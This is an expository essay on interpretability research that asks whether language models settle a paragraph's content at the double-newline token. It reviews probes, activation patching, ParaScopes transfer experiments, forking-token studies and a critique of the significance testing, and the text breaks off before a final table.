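# Is a paragraph's content decided at its first token? Testing language models with activation probes

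## How a language model writes a paragraph, and what an activation is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce each token, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Among other things, researchers examine activations for information about text the model has not written yet. Some study how much information about the next paragraph the activations already contain when the model has finished one paragraph but not begun the next.

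*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt for 50 words about cleaning your house and then 50 words about monster trucks, one paragraph each. Suppose the model has written the cleaning paragraph and the blank line after it, which a computer stores as a double newline, "\n\n", but nothing yet about trucks. The activations at that point very probably carry some information about trucks, since the prompt names them and the next word has to fit, but it is uncertain how much. They might carry little beyond the topic and a likely first word, or they might carry the points the paragraph will make, in order.

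The question in this form comes from *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, a short workshop paper in which Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) asked to what degree models "decide the content of a paragraph at its onset". They reported that the activations at the double newline alone carry a good deal of information about what follows. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model between one token and the next.

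### From one token to the next

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The ordinary-sized model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses 4,096 numbers per token.

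The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network also known as a feed-forward block) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the update that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write down for one position and one layer is:

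- x_mid = x_old + attention output
- x_new = x_mid + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no computing itself, but layers pass information to one another through it. What one layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. Every position in the text has its own stream. When researchers say "the activations at a token", they usually mean the contents of that token's stream after one layer or after every layer. For the 32-layer model, the full set is 32 × 4,096, or about 131,000, numbers per token.

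Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j up to and including i, turns these scores into weights a(i,j) that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

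output at i = Σ a(i,j) · value(j), for all j ≤ i

A final matrix maps the result back to the length of the stream. In the running example, a head at the double newline might have a query that matches the key of "trucks" in the prompt. The head would then give that position a high weight and add information about trucks to the double newline's stream, even though the token itself has nothing to do with trucks.

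The condition j ≤ i means that no position receives information from later positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out that only the latest position therefore has access to the whole text so far, which makes it an obvious place to look for anything that depends on all of that text.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the latest position by one more matrix and gets a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

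P(token k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. Suppose only three tokens were possible after the double newline, "Monster", "When" and "The", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.3, the value Pochinkov's group used in both papers, they are about 96, 3 and 0.1 per cent. A program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole process for the next position.

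The draw happens outside the network, after the activations at that position are complete. The activations at the double newline can therefore encode the probability of each possible first word, but not which word will be drawn. A paragraph that begins with "When" will probably open differently from one that begins with "Monster". A low temperature makes such differences between draws less common.

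### What later tokens can look up

The keys and values at a position depend only on the text up to that position, so they don't change as the text grows. Programs that run language models store them and compute new ones only for the newest token. The fifth word of the truck paragraph can therefore attend directly to "monster trucks" in the prompt, to any word of the cleaning paragraph, and to the double newline.

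A model could therefore store little at the double newline beyond what it needs for the next word, go back to the prompt at every later step, and still write a coherent paragraph about trucks. So if a decoder finds few details at the double newline, they may still be recoverable from across the stored keys and values. Pochinkov and colleagues list this as a limitation of *ParaScopes*, since planning information may be spread over many tokens.

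An attention head in a given layer reads the streams as the previous layer left them. Later tokens therefore can't read the last layer's output at the double newline, because no attention layer comes after it. That output affects only the choice of the next token. A researcher who finds the word "Monster" in the last layer has found the next-word prediction, which is there by design, and would need other evidence that the model represents anything beyond the next word.

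The 2024 paper has some evidence on how much later tokens draw on distant text. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, write 1,000 texts on 20 pairs of topics and averaged the attention weights around the change of topic. The tokens attended almost exclusively to tokens in their own paragraph. This doesn't establish that the start of a paragraph has to carry a good summary of what the prompt asks for, because later tokens could still draw on the prompt directly. The averages cover only the text near the topic change and combine all the heads in a layer, and a single head with a modest weight on "monster trucks" in the prompt could be enough to keep the paragraph on its topic.

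### Which token counts as the first

"The first token of a paragraph" can mean either the boundary token or the first word token. The boundary token is the double newline, where the model predicts the first word of the new paragraph. The first word token is that word (or its first piece), which the program samples next. The boundary state is the contents of the residual stream at the boundary token, at one layer or at all of them.

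The difference is only one position, but it affects how strong the evidence is. If the first word token is "Monster", its embedding goes straight into the stream at that position, so a decoder that predicts a paragraph about trucks has more or less read the topic from that word. The boundary token's embedding, however, is the same in every text. *ParaScopes* also ran the prompt with polycystic kidney disease in place of monster trucks, and any difference between the two boundary states must have come from earlier tokens through attention. The boundary token is therefore the stricter place to test, and an experiment at the first word token needs some way to discount the information in that word.

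The double newline is also practical because a program can find it without judging where a topic ends. Pochinkov's group define a paragraph as the text between two double newlines, which they found to match natural divisions in most cases. The model predicts the break as it predicts any other text, so the end of a paragraph is only a probability until the break appears. *Paragraph Segmentation Revisited* (2025), a study of how to divide transcripts of speech into paragraphs, uses these probabilities. At the end of each sentence, its method compares the probability of plain punctuation with that of punctuation followed by a double newline, and inserts a break when the second is higher.

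Tokenizers differ in how they handle the end of a paragraph. Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, merges a full stop and the double newline after it into one token, while Gemma 2 keeps them apart. Llama therefore has no separate activation at the full stop to compare with the one at the paragraph break. For this reason, *ParaScopes* uses a Llama model for most of its experiments but switches to Gemma 2 9B to test where information about the new paragraph first appears.

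In that test they took the activations of single tokens, up to ten positions on either side of the boundary, and copied each set into a run of the model with an otherwise empty prompt. They let the model continue from there and measured how similar the result was to the real second paragraph, on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 for tokens before the boundary, 0.48 at the boundary token and 0.65 after it. The higher score after the boundary is expected, because those tokens' streams start from the new paragraph's own words. The jump at the boundary is more interesting, because none of the new paragraph has been written yet. A blog post on the same project, *ParaScopes: Do Language Models Plan the Upcoming Paragraph?*, describes the double newline as the first of many tokens that carry information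 about the coming paragraph, and says explicitly that it isn't unique.

### Probes and patching

Researchers have two basic tools for finding out what an activation carries. A probe is a small model that they train to predict some property from activations. The commonest kind is linear. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives the standard form for a yes-or-no property, which is logistic regression:

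P(yes) = σ(x · w)

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for the running example, one would collect boundary states from many texts, half followed by a truck paragraph and half by a kidney paragraph, then fit w on most of them and test it on the rest. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, a boundary state of (1.5, 0.5) and weights of (2, −1) give x · w = 2.5. Since σ(2.5) is about 0.92, the probe's estimate is a 92 per cent chance that a truck paragraph follows.

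If a probe does well on new texts, that shows the property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model uses the information. A powerful probe can also infer the property from things that merely correlate with it, a concern Pochinkov and colleagues raise about their own method. A probe's failure is inconclusive too, because the activations may contain the information in a form that probe can't detect.

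Patching intervenes in the model instead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs, with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The right answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", where the right answer is "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

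If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", the swapped activation matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the move by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no change from the second run and 1 means a full return to the first. If the difference were 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and 2 in the third (again invented numbers), the patch would score (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

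For paragraphs, the researcher patches the boundary state and looks at the text the model then writes, rather than at one word, as in the landmark example. If the boundary state from the truck text were put into the kidney text and the model then wrote about trucks, that would be evidence that its writing depends on the information in the boundary state. A probe on the same activations could not establish this, and the two methods sometimes give different results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from three families on rhyming couplets. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in all three families, but patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

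## What it means for content to be decided

Ma and Rui's probes could predict the coming rhyme even in models that made no use of that information. Whether those models had "decided" the rhyme depends on what the word means. Applied to the next paragraph, it can mean at least four things:

- **Determined:** the prefix (all the text before the point studied, including the prompt) fixes the content, so the model writes the same thing if it continues from there again.
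- **Decodable:** a probe or other decoder predicts the content from the boundary state better than a stated baseline.
- **Better than the text:** the boundary state predicts the content better than a text-only predictor, which reads the same prefix but has no access to the model's activations.
- **Used:** altering the information in the activations changes what the model writes in the predicted way.

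Each of these can hold without the next. Suppose the prompt contains a 50-word paragraph about monster trucks and an instruction to copy it out after the cleaning paragraph. A capable model will write the same 50 words nearly every time, so the content is determined. But the model can look up each word in the prompt as it writes, so a decoder given only the boundary state may recover almost none of the content.

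With the original prompt, which only names the topic, a decoder may well find "trucks" in the boundary state. Anyone who reads the prompt could also predict "trucks", so the content is decodable, but the activations predict it no better than the prompt's text does.

Suppose the model learned in training to start with engine size whenever trucks come after housework. An outside reader wouldn't guess that the paragraph will open with engine size, but a probe could detect this if the model has already computed it at the double newline. If the model computes it again from the prompt at later tokens, a researcher could erase the earlier copy without changing the paragraph.

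The comparison with text always depends on the choice of predictor. The model computes the boundary state from the prefix, so a reader with the model's weights and enough time could work out everything in it. The four claims are also not strictly ordered by strength. A model might depend on the word "trucks" in its boundary state even though the prompt makes the topic obvious. The model then uses the information, but a predictor could get it just as well from the text.

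Pochinkov and colleagues define planning by decodability. A model plans at the scale of a paragraph, under this definition, if paragraph-scale content can be decoded from its activations before the model writes it. This makes the question testable, but it also counts a topic that the model has merely taken from the prompt as a plan.

### Explicit and implicit steering

Pochinkov also distinguishes two ways a model might arrive at its content. In explicit steering, the model represents some later state of the text and steers toward it reliably, even after a disturbance. In implicit steering, the model follows well-learned steps from the current text to the next piece without representing a later state, and a disturbance may lead it to continue differently.

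In a later post, *Axes of planning in LLMs*, he gives the example of two robots that each walk a mile north every day. One wants to reach the North Pole and the other doesn't. They behave identically on open ground, but if a lake blocked the way, only the first would have a reason to go around it.

A comparable test for text would insert a stray sentence about car insurance into the truck paragraph. A model that had represented a closing point about safety rules might return to it, while a model without one might carry on about insurance. But the model could also get back to trucks by attending to "monster trucks" in the prompt, so a return to something the prompt never mentioned, such as safety rules, would be better evidence.

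*Axes of planning in LLMs* also uses constraints to distinguish implicit from explicit planning. Implicit planning is saving information or doing some computation early because that tends to be useful later. Explicit planning is recognising a constraint on later text and changing the present text to suit it, as a poet does when a line has to end on a particular rhyme. Pochinkov considers his ParaScopes work moderate evidence of paragraph-scale planning, but says it did little to test implicit against explicit planning. A decoder would have trouble separating the two. If the model has learned that descriptions of vehicles usually give size before history, a probe might predict that order from the boundary state even if the model never represents the finished paragraph.

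### How much a boundary state can predict

Because a program draws each token at random, there is a limit to what any probe can predict. Let C be the prefix, h the boundary state and Y the content of the sampled paragraph. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the prefix and exactly how the model responds to it. The mutual information I(C;Y) is the difference between the two, or how much the prefix says about the content. The model computes h from C, and the random draws come afterwards, so h cannot carry more information about Y than C does:

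I(h;Y) ≤ I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

Suppose that after each prompt in a set, the model is equally likely to write about trucks or kidney disease, and the first word it samples determines which. H(Y) and H(Y|C) are then both one bit, so the mutual information is zero. No probe at the boundary token, however powerful, can do better than 50 per cent, because the word that determines the topic hasn't been sampled yet.

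Now suppose half the prompts lead to trucks 90 per cent of the time, and the other half lead to kidney disease 90 per cent of the time. Over the whole set the topics are still equally common, so H(Y) is again one bit. The uncertainty that remains after the prefix is smaller:

H(Y|C) = −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The boundary state can therefore carry up to 0.53 bits about the topic. The best possible probe always predicts the favoured topic and is right 90 per cent of the time, so a probe that scored 88 per cent would have recovered nearly all the available information. More generally, a probe's accuracy cannot exceed the probability of the most likely outcome, averaged over the prefixes. A probe trained to predict the probabilities themselves has no such limit, because a boundary state could encode "90 per cent trucks" exactly.

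A lower sampling temperature leaves less of a paragraph undecided. In the earlier example with three possible first words, the entropy of the first word is 1.20 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.23 bits at 0.3, the temperature used in the ParaScopes experiments. The prefix probably determined more of each paragraph in those experiments than it would have at a temperature of 1.

In greedy decoding, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so H(Y|C) is zero and the prompt determines every word of the paragraph and of any paragraphs after it. This is true of any model, even one that looks only at the previous word and writes the word that most often follows it. Such a model plans nothing, so the fact that content is determined is little evidence of planning.

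Greedy text can also depend on a narrow margin between two possible tokens. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) compares greedy solutions to three school maths problems by Llama 3.2 3B, with and without a change that weakens the model's preference for common words. Each pair of solutions is identical up to a single token. In one problem, the unmodified model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left out the birthday host. The modified model wrote "invited" instead, counted the host and reached the right answer. These three pairs are illustrations, and the paper doesn't present them as a causal analysis of the token where the solutions diverge.

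The bound also depends on what counts as content. A 50-token paragraph with one bit of freedom at each token has about 10¹⁵ possible versions, but many of them could be paraphrases of each other. The topic may be determined while the points are only likely and the wording can still vary widely. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are trying to predict the topic, the points or the wording.

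### Regeneration and revealed tokens

The direct way to measure how much a prefix determines is to have the model continue from it again and compare the new text with the original. The average similarity is called the regeneration ceiling. For Llama 3.2 3B, Pochinkov and colleagues report an average embedding similarity of 0.82, against 0.20 for text written from an empty prompt. When they had GPT-4o-mini grade the pairs, it rated 99 per cent of the regenerated paragraphs as being in at least a related subject area, but only 79 per cent as sharing a moderate level of detail with the original.

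At this temperature, the prefix nearly always fixes the general subject but is less reliable about the details. The 79 per cent may understate how reliable it is, because the grading scale gives the lowest score when neither text has details to compare, and the dataset counts headings as paragraphs.

The decoders in the same paper scored well below the regenerated text. Regeneration is only a practical ceiling, though, because a decoder that finds the most typical continuation can in principle beat a random sample. Suppose a prefix leads to trucks 80 per cent of the time and to kidney disease otherwise. A fresh sample matches the original topic with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whereas a decoder that always answers "trucks" is right 80 per cent of the time.

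Pochinkov and colleagues also tested how quickly a paragraph's content becomes clear as it is written. They gave the model an empty prompt followed by the first k tokens of the true paragraph and let it write the rest, a baseline they call "cheat-k". With 10 tokens, the generated text was already close to the regeneration ceiling in embedding similarity, and with 20 it was about as good as with 100.

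They mention two possible confounders. Embedding models tend to give extra weight to the first few tokens of a text, and here those tokens come from the true paragraph. With very short texts, the model may also keep writing where it would have stopped if it had seen the full context. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o-mini graded only 51 per cent of the ten-token continuations as reaching a related subject area, compared with 99 per cent for regeneration. The curve may flatten early partly because embedding similarity misses differences that a reader would notice.

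This curve measures how much a model that hasn't seen the prompt can infer about a paragraph's content from its opening. Even a perfect version of it would not show when the content was decided. If the prompt asked for trucks, the topic was fixed before the paragraph began, and the revealed tokens only help the model infer it. The curve could look exactly the same if the first sampled word determined whether the paragraph was about trucks or kidney disease. Telling these cases apart requires keeping the full prefix and sampling again from successive points in the text.

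### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5. Their hypothesis was that text contains individual "forking tokens", which lead to a very different outcome if the model draws a probable alternative instead. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes one complete response, called the base path.
2. At each position, the researchers take up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent and sample 30 continuations from each.
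3. A second model reads every continuation and extracts its outcome, such as the final answer to a question.
4. The researchers combine the outcomes, weighted by probability, into one distribution for each position.

Leaving out the weighting of individual continuations, the distribution at position t is

o(t) = Σ p(w | text before t) · o(t,w), for all candidate tokens w

where o(t,w) is the distribution of outcomes after token w. The procedure takes about a million tokens per base path, so they analysed only 30 examples from each of seven tasks.

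In one question about actresses, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token. There the model named the wrong actress, Mia Sara, in its first step of reasoning, and nearly all the probability moved to her. This change is easy to understand because the answer depends on which actress the model names. In a maths problem, however, the likely answer changed depending on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by", even though the bracket only introduced extra information.

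Two statistics summarise the tasks. The first is the share of examples in which a statistical model found at least one abrupt change in o(t). The second is a survival rate, the chance of reaching the end without drawing a token that shifts the outcome distribution by more than a set threshold. Bigelow and colleagues report:

| Task | Examples with an abrupt change | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
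| Tracking a coin flip | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (maths, multiple choice) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (maths, free answer) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories | 7% | 0.27 |

The stories are the closest to ordinary paragraphs. The model received an opening sentence and had to finish with one of two given endings. Abrupt changes were rare, yet the survival rate was low. Both can be true because an alternative with a 5 per cent probability hardly moves the average at its own position, while many small risks add up over a text. With a 1 per cent risk at each of 100 tokens, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The threshold is also high, corresponding to a shift of about 42 percentage points in the probability of either ending.

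But a choice between two endings is a coarse measure of content. Two stories can share an ending and have quite different events in the middle, so the low rate of abrupt changes doesn't show that the opening sentence fixed the plot.

Bigelow and colleagues use the sentence "Billy woke up in a…" to connect forks to planning. Someone who meant to say "hotel" and said "hole" by mistake would be unlikely to change the story to fit, but a language model might. They suggest that people usually have some intention before they speak, whereas models may settle what to say one token at a time. In Pochinkov's terms, this would be implicit steering. But the activations before a fork could still encode the main events of both stories, with the hotel story at 60 per cent and the hole story at 40, and sampling would then select one.

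Uncertainty about the next token does not show that there is a fork either. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) criticises methods that look for forks wherever the next token has high entropy, because they also pick out choices such as "company" against "company's". Its own method samples continuations to see whether the choice affects the later text. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) analyses diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order. Its definition of a fork excludes such choices by requiring that knowing either the fork token or the outcome largely fixes the other. The first word in the one-bit example meets this definition, since it settles whether the paragraph is about trucks or kidneys.

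In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) resampled after each sentence instead of each token. They ran six tests of behaviour, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request, on four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They sampled ten responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1. Between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts produced both possible behaviours, depending on the model and the test.

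For the remaining prompts, Kortukov and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively decided before it began to reason. Ten matching samples are fairly weak evidence of that, because a model that behaved differently 5 per cent of the time would still produce ten matching samples about 60 per cent of the time.

They also give an example in which the opening seems to matter a great deal. When a response to one prompt began with a sentence starting "Okay, so I need to", the model complied in seven of ten continuations, compared with four of ten after a sentence starting "Alright, so I need to". With so few continuations, the difference could easily be chance.

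### Predicting forks from activations

Sampling thousands of continuations takes a lot of compute, and Bigelow's group wondered whether hidden activations could be used instead. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, using Llama 3.2 3B on ten maths questions. They computed the outcome distribution at each token by resampling and trained linear probes to predict it from the residual stream at that token.

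Zur and colleagues scored the probes by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution equals the real one. The probe on the best layer scored 0.11, while always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85. A probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text scored 0.19, which suggests that Llama's own activations carry some information about the outcome beyond what is in the text. The evidence is weak, though, because there were few questions and the held-out token positions used for testing apparently came from the same texts as the training positions. Neighbouring positions in a text often have nearly the same outcome distribution.

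They also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer by adding a vector to its activations. In their main example, this worked fairly well up to the 114th token, "loss", and hardly at all afterwards. The outcome distribution also shifted sharply at that token.

Kortukov and colleagues used separate prompts for training and testing, which is a stricter check. Their linear probes read the residual stream at the end of each sentence and predicted how likely the model was to show a given behaviour from there on. The probes identified the more likely behaviour in 64 to 91 per cent of cases. The estimated probabilities were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for behaviours in free-form answers and by 20 to 30 for multiple-choice questions. These figures include sentences late in the response, some in the final answer, where the text may already show what the model is doing. Accuracy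 before the first sentence could be lower.

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B to each of 500,000 prompts and averaged the activations over each answer. They then trained several models to predict this average, and how much it varies between answers, from the activations on the prompt alone, before the first token of the answer. The predicted variation estimates how much the prompt leaves open. The predicted and actual variation had a rank correlation of up to 0.83 on new prompts from the same source, and the same predictor reached 0.61 and 0.68 on two other sets of prompts.

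So the activations on the prompt predicted well which answers would vary most, although the predictors overestimated the amount. The predictor with the highest correlation gave about one and a half times the real variance on the original source and nearly twice on one of the others. An average over the whole answer also loses the order of its points. He and Jiralerspong also found that activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted the average almost as well. Much of what the activations predicted may therefore be information that any capable model could get from reading the prompt.

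## Moving the double-newline activations into an empty prompt

A probe returns a probability or a vector, so it gives only an indirect idea of the paragraph the model was about to write. In the 2024 experiment that began this line of work, Pochinkov and colleagues used the language model itself as the decoder. They copied the boundary state from one run into a second run that had nothing else to go on, and let the model write a paragraph from it. The procedure was:

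1. They gave Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, prompts that asked for a set number of words on one topic and then the same number on another, without headings or comments. They used 20 pairs of topics. The model wrote 50 texts for each pair at a temperature of 0.3, or 1,000 texts in all.
2. For each text, they saved the boundary state between the two paragraphs at every layer.
3. They started a new run in which the prompt was only a double newline, after the marker that opens every text. At every layer, they overwrote the activations at that double newline with the saved ones.
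4. The model continued from there. They called the result the transferred text.
5. A sentence-embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turned the transferred text and the original paragraph into vectors. The researchers then measured the cosine distance between them, which is one minus the cosine similarity. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and close to 1 for unrelated texts.

For comparison, the model also wrote from the same empty prompt with no activations copied in, and from the empty prompt plus the first one or two tokens of the original paragraph. The mean distances to the original were:

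| Starting point | Mean cosine distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.973 | 0.06 |
| Empty prompt and one revealed token | 0.616 | 0.293 |
| Empty prompt and two revealed tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| Transferred boundary state | 0.214 | 0.210 |

The transferred texts were far closer to the originals than texts from an empty prompt, and somewhat closer than texts that started with two correct tokens. The standard deviation of their distances is about as large as the mean. Since a cosine distance can't be negative, the distribution must be lopsided, with many texts very close to the original and some far away. Pochinkov's group later saw the same pattern in a different model, where the method often produced texts that either missed the subject completely or continued quite accurately.

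The researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the double newline, so the new paragraph's tokens can attend to the same keys and values there as in the original run, but not to those of the prompt or the first paragraph. The experiment is therefore close to deleting the stored keys and values of every earlier token except the double newline, then checking how much of the original paragraph's content the model still generates.

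### The model as its own decoder

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more general version of this method earlier that year. A Patchscope copies an activation from one run into another, with a prompt that encourages the model to put the activation's content into words. The researcher chooses the second prompt, the position and layer to overwrite, the decoding model, and any function to apply to the activation before inserting it.

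Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, give an example with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". They save the activation at "Wales" after each layer of a 40-layer model. Their second prompt lists a few names, such as Syria and Samsung, with short descriptions, and ends with a placeholder. They replace the placeholder's activation with a saved one, and the model writes a description based on it. In their examples, the model usually identified the name within the first 20 layers.

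Pochinkov's transfer method is a Patchscope with an empty second prompt. Because the prompt contains no instruction to describe the activation, the model continues writing. The transfer also overwrites every layer, whereas a Patchscope usually overwrites one.

After the patch, nothing more from the original prompt can enter the second run, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the model's later computation can add information that the activation never contained. Suppose the boundary state held only the words "monster trucks". Gemma could still write about huge tyres and crushed cars, because it learned in training that texts about monster trucks mention them. The original paragraph would probably mention them for the same reason, especially at a temperature of 0.3. So even if the details match, they may not have been in the boundary state.

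The transfer also can't show that the model uses the boundary state when it writes normally, because in the empty prompt the model has no other source for the topic. The result is therefore evidence that the paragraph's content can be decoded from the boundary state, with the language model acting as a very powerful decoder.

### Topic, opening words and the next token

Every prompt named its second topic, so a predictor that saw only the text could also have got the subject right. *Patchscopes*-style methods in general have this problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared descriptions based on activations with answers from a model that read only the input text, and found that the activations added nothing on some tasks.

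The 2024 paper has no control in which the model writes a paragraph from the topic's name alone, for instance in response to "Tell me about monster trucks in 50 words". If these paragraphs were also about 0.21 from the originals, the double-newline activations would not need to carry anything beyond the topic. The paper also lacks a regeneration ceiling for these prompts, so we can't tell how much of the remaining distance is ordinary variation between samples.

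Pochinkov and colleagues compare each transferred text with its own original. The 50 texts per prompt would also allow a stricter test of whether each transferred text is closer to its own original than to the other 49 on the same topic. It should be closer if the boundary state carries information about that particular paragraph. Otherwise, the method has recovered something common to all 50, such as the topic or the usual way the model introduces it. The paper also includes a two-dimensional map in which the transferred texts for each prompt lie near that prompt's originals, but we would expect this even if only the topic had transferred.

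The opening words of the original paragraphs make the baselines harder to interpret. In all three examples in the paper's appendix, the paragraph begins with all or most of its topic's name. If "Monster" and "trucks" are one token each, a baseline with two revealed tokens includes the entire topic. This probably explains why revealing two tokens lowers the mean distance from 0.973 to 0.303. For many texts, then, the experiment compares two ways of giving the model the topic, and the transfer works slightly better.

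Embedding models may exaggerate the effect of a shared opening. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text at different places in documents and measured how much the embedding changed. Inserting it at the beginning lowered similarity to the original document by up to 12.3 per cent more than inserting it at the end. The first sentence still had extra weight when they shuffled the sentences, so the cause isn't just that writers put the main point first. They didn't test all-mpnet-base-v2, but if it has the same bias, it would score two paragraphs that both open with "Monster trucks are" as more alike than their full contents justify.

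Copying the final layer passes on the next-token prediction, which gives the transferred text another advantage. Pochinkov and colleagues added the revealed-token baselines to correct for this.

The baseline with one revealed token is a fair, perhaps generous, correction for the first word, because it receives the word that actually came next, while the transferred run samples a new word from the original probabilities. Yet the transferred texts were closer to the originals than the baseline texts were, by 0.40. The next-token prediction can't explain that difference, so the other layers at the double newline must have provided useful information to later tokens. With a topic like monster trucks, though, that information might be little more than the second word. The paper concludes that the first two tokens seem to contain most of the information, but not all of it.

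### Three harder topics

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried more complex topics to see whether the boundary state carries more than the next word or two. They tested dozens of examples informally, did not score the outputs, and found that the double newline captured only part of the topic. The appendix shows three transferred outputs for each of three topics.

One original paragraph began "Alternative energy storage is now a crucial topic". All three transferred texts began with "Alternative energy sources" and went on to discuss solar and wind power. They were about energy, but not about storage, the original's subject. The first word and a general tendency to write about energy would be enough to produce these texts.

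The transfer failed completely when the topic was recent findings in astrophysics. The original began with "Astrophysics has recently made strides", but two of the transferred texts began with recent advances in artificial intelligence and the third with recent research on AI in healthcare. All three opened with "Recent". If the researchers copied the final layer exactly, the first word came from the same probabilities as in the original run, so "Recent" was presumably a likely opening there too. In the original run, the model could have attended to "astrophysics" in the prompt after writing "Recent". In the empty prompt it had only the boundary state, which apparently didn't carry the topic strongly enough to direct the next few words.

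The third topic, renewable energy, gives the best evidence that the boundary state can carry a topic past the next few tokens. All three transferred texts began with a disclaimer. In two of them, the model wrote more than 20 words saying that the information was for general knowledge and did not replace professional advice, then started a sentence about renewable energy sources. Nothing in the disclaimer suggests energy, so the model must have obtained the topic from the boundary state after writing the disclaimer, since the context contained no other text.

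In the remaining case, the text after the disclaimer was about AI in healthcare. The astrophysics example also produced that subject, so it may be what Gemma tends to write about when it has lost the topic. Pochinkov and colleagues call the disclaimer case very unusual, and two successes out of three are too few to estimate a rate. But the example suggests a better experiment, which would force the model to write the same neutral opening sentence in every run and score only the text after it. This would remove the advantage of a shared first word and make the revealed-token baselines uninformative about the topic.

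### The significance test

The claim that the boundary state outperforms two revealed tokens depends on a difference of 0.089 in mean distance. Pochinkov and colleagues report a t-statistic of −8.79 for it, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and the minus sign here only reflects the order of subtraction. The rounded figures in the paper give nearly the same value if one treats each condition as 1,000 independent texts:

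t = (0.303 − 0.214) / √(0.239²/1000 + 0.210²/1000) ≈ 8.8

But the texts came from only 20 prompts. At a temperature of 0.3, 50 paragraphs about monster trucks are likely to start in much the same way, so if two revealed tokens are enough to identify the topic in one of them, they probably are in most. Another paragraph about monster trucks would therefore add much less information than one about a new topic.

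Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that several answers to the same question are not independent draws, so a standard error that treats them as independent is usually too small. When he corrected for related questions in two reading tests and a multilingual maths test, the standard errors grew by a factor of 1.1 to 3. The software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related answers.

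Suppose there are m texts per prompt, and the scores of any two texts from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the overall mean is then larger than it would be for independent texts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is 50. The paper doesn't give ρ, so any value is an assumption. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the 1,000 texts are equivalent to about 39 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 25.5, about 5.05, which reduces t from 8.79 to about 1.7. The difference is then no longer significant at the 5 per cent level, which requires a t of about 2.

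The same calculation for other values of ρ, and for the comparison with one revealed token, gives:

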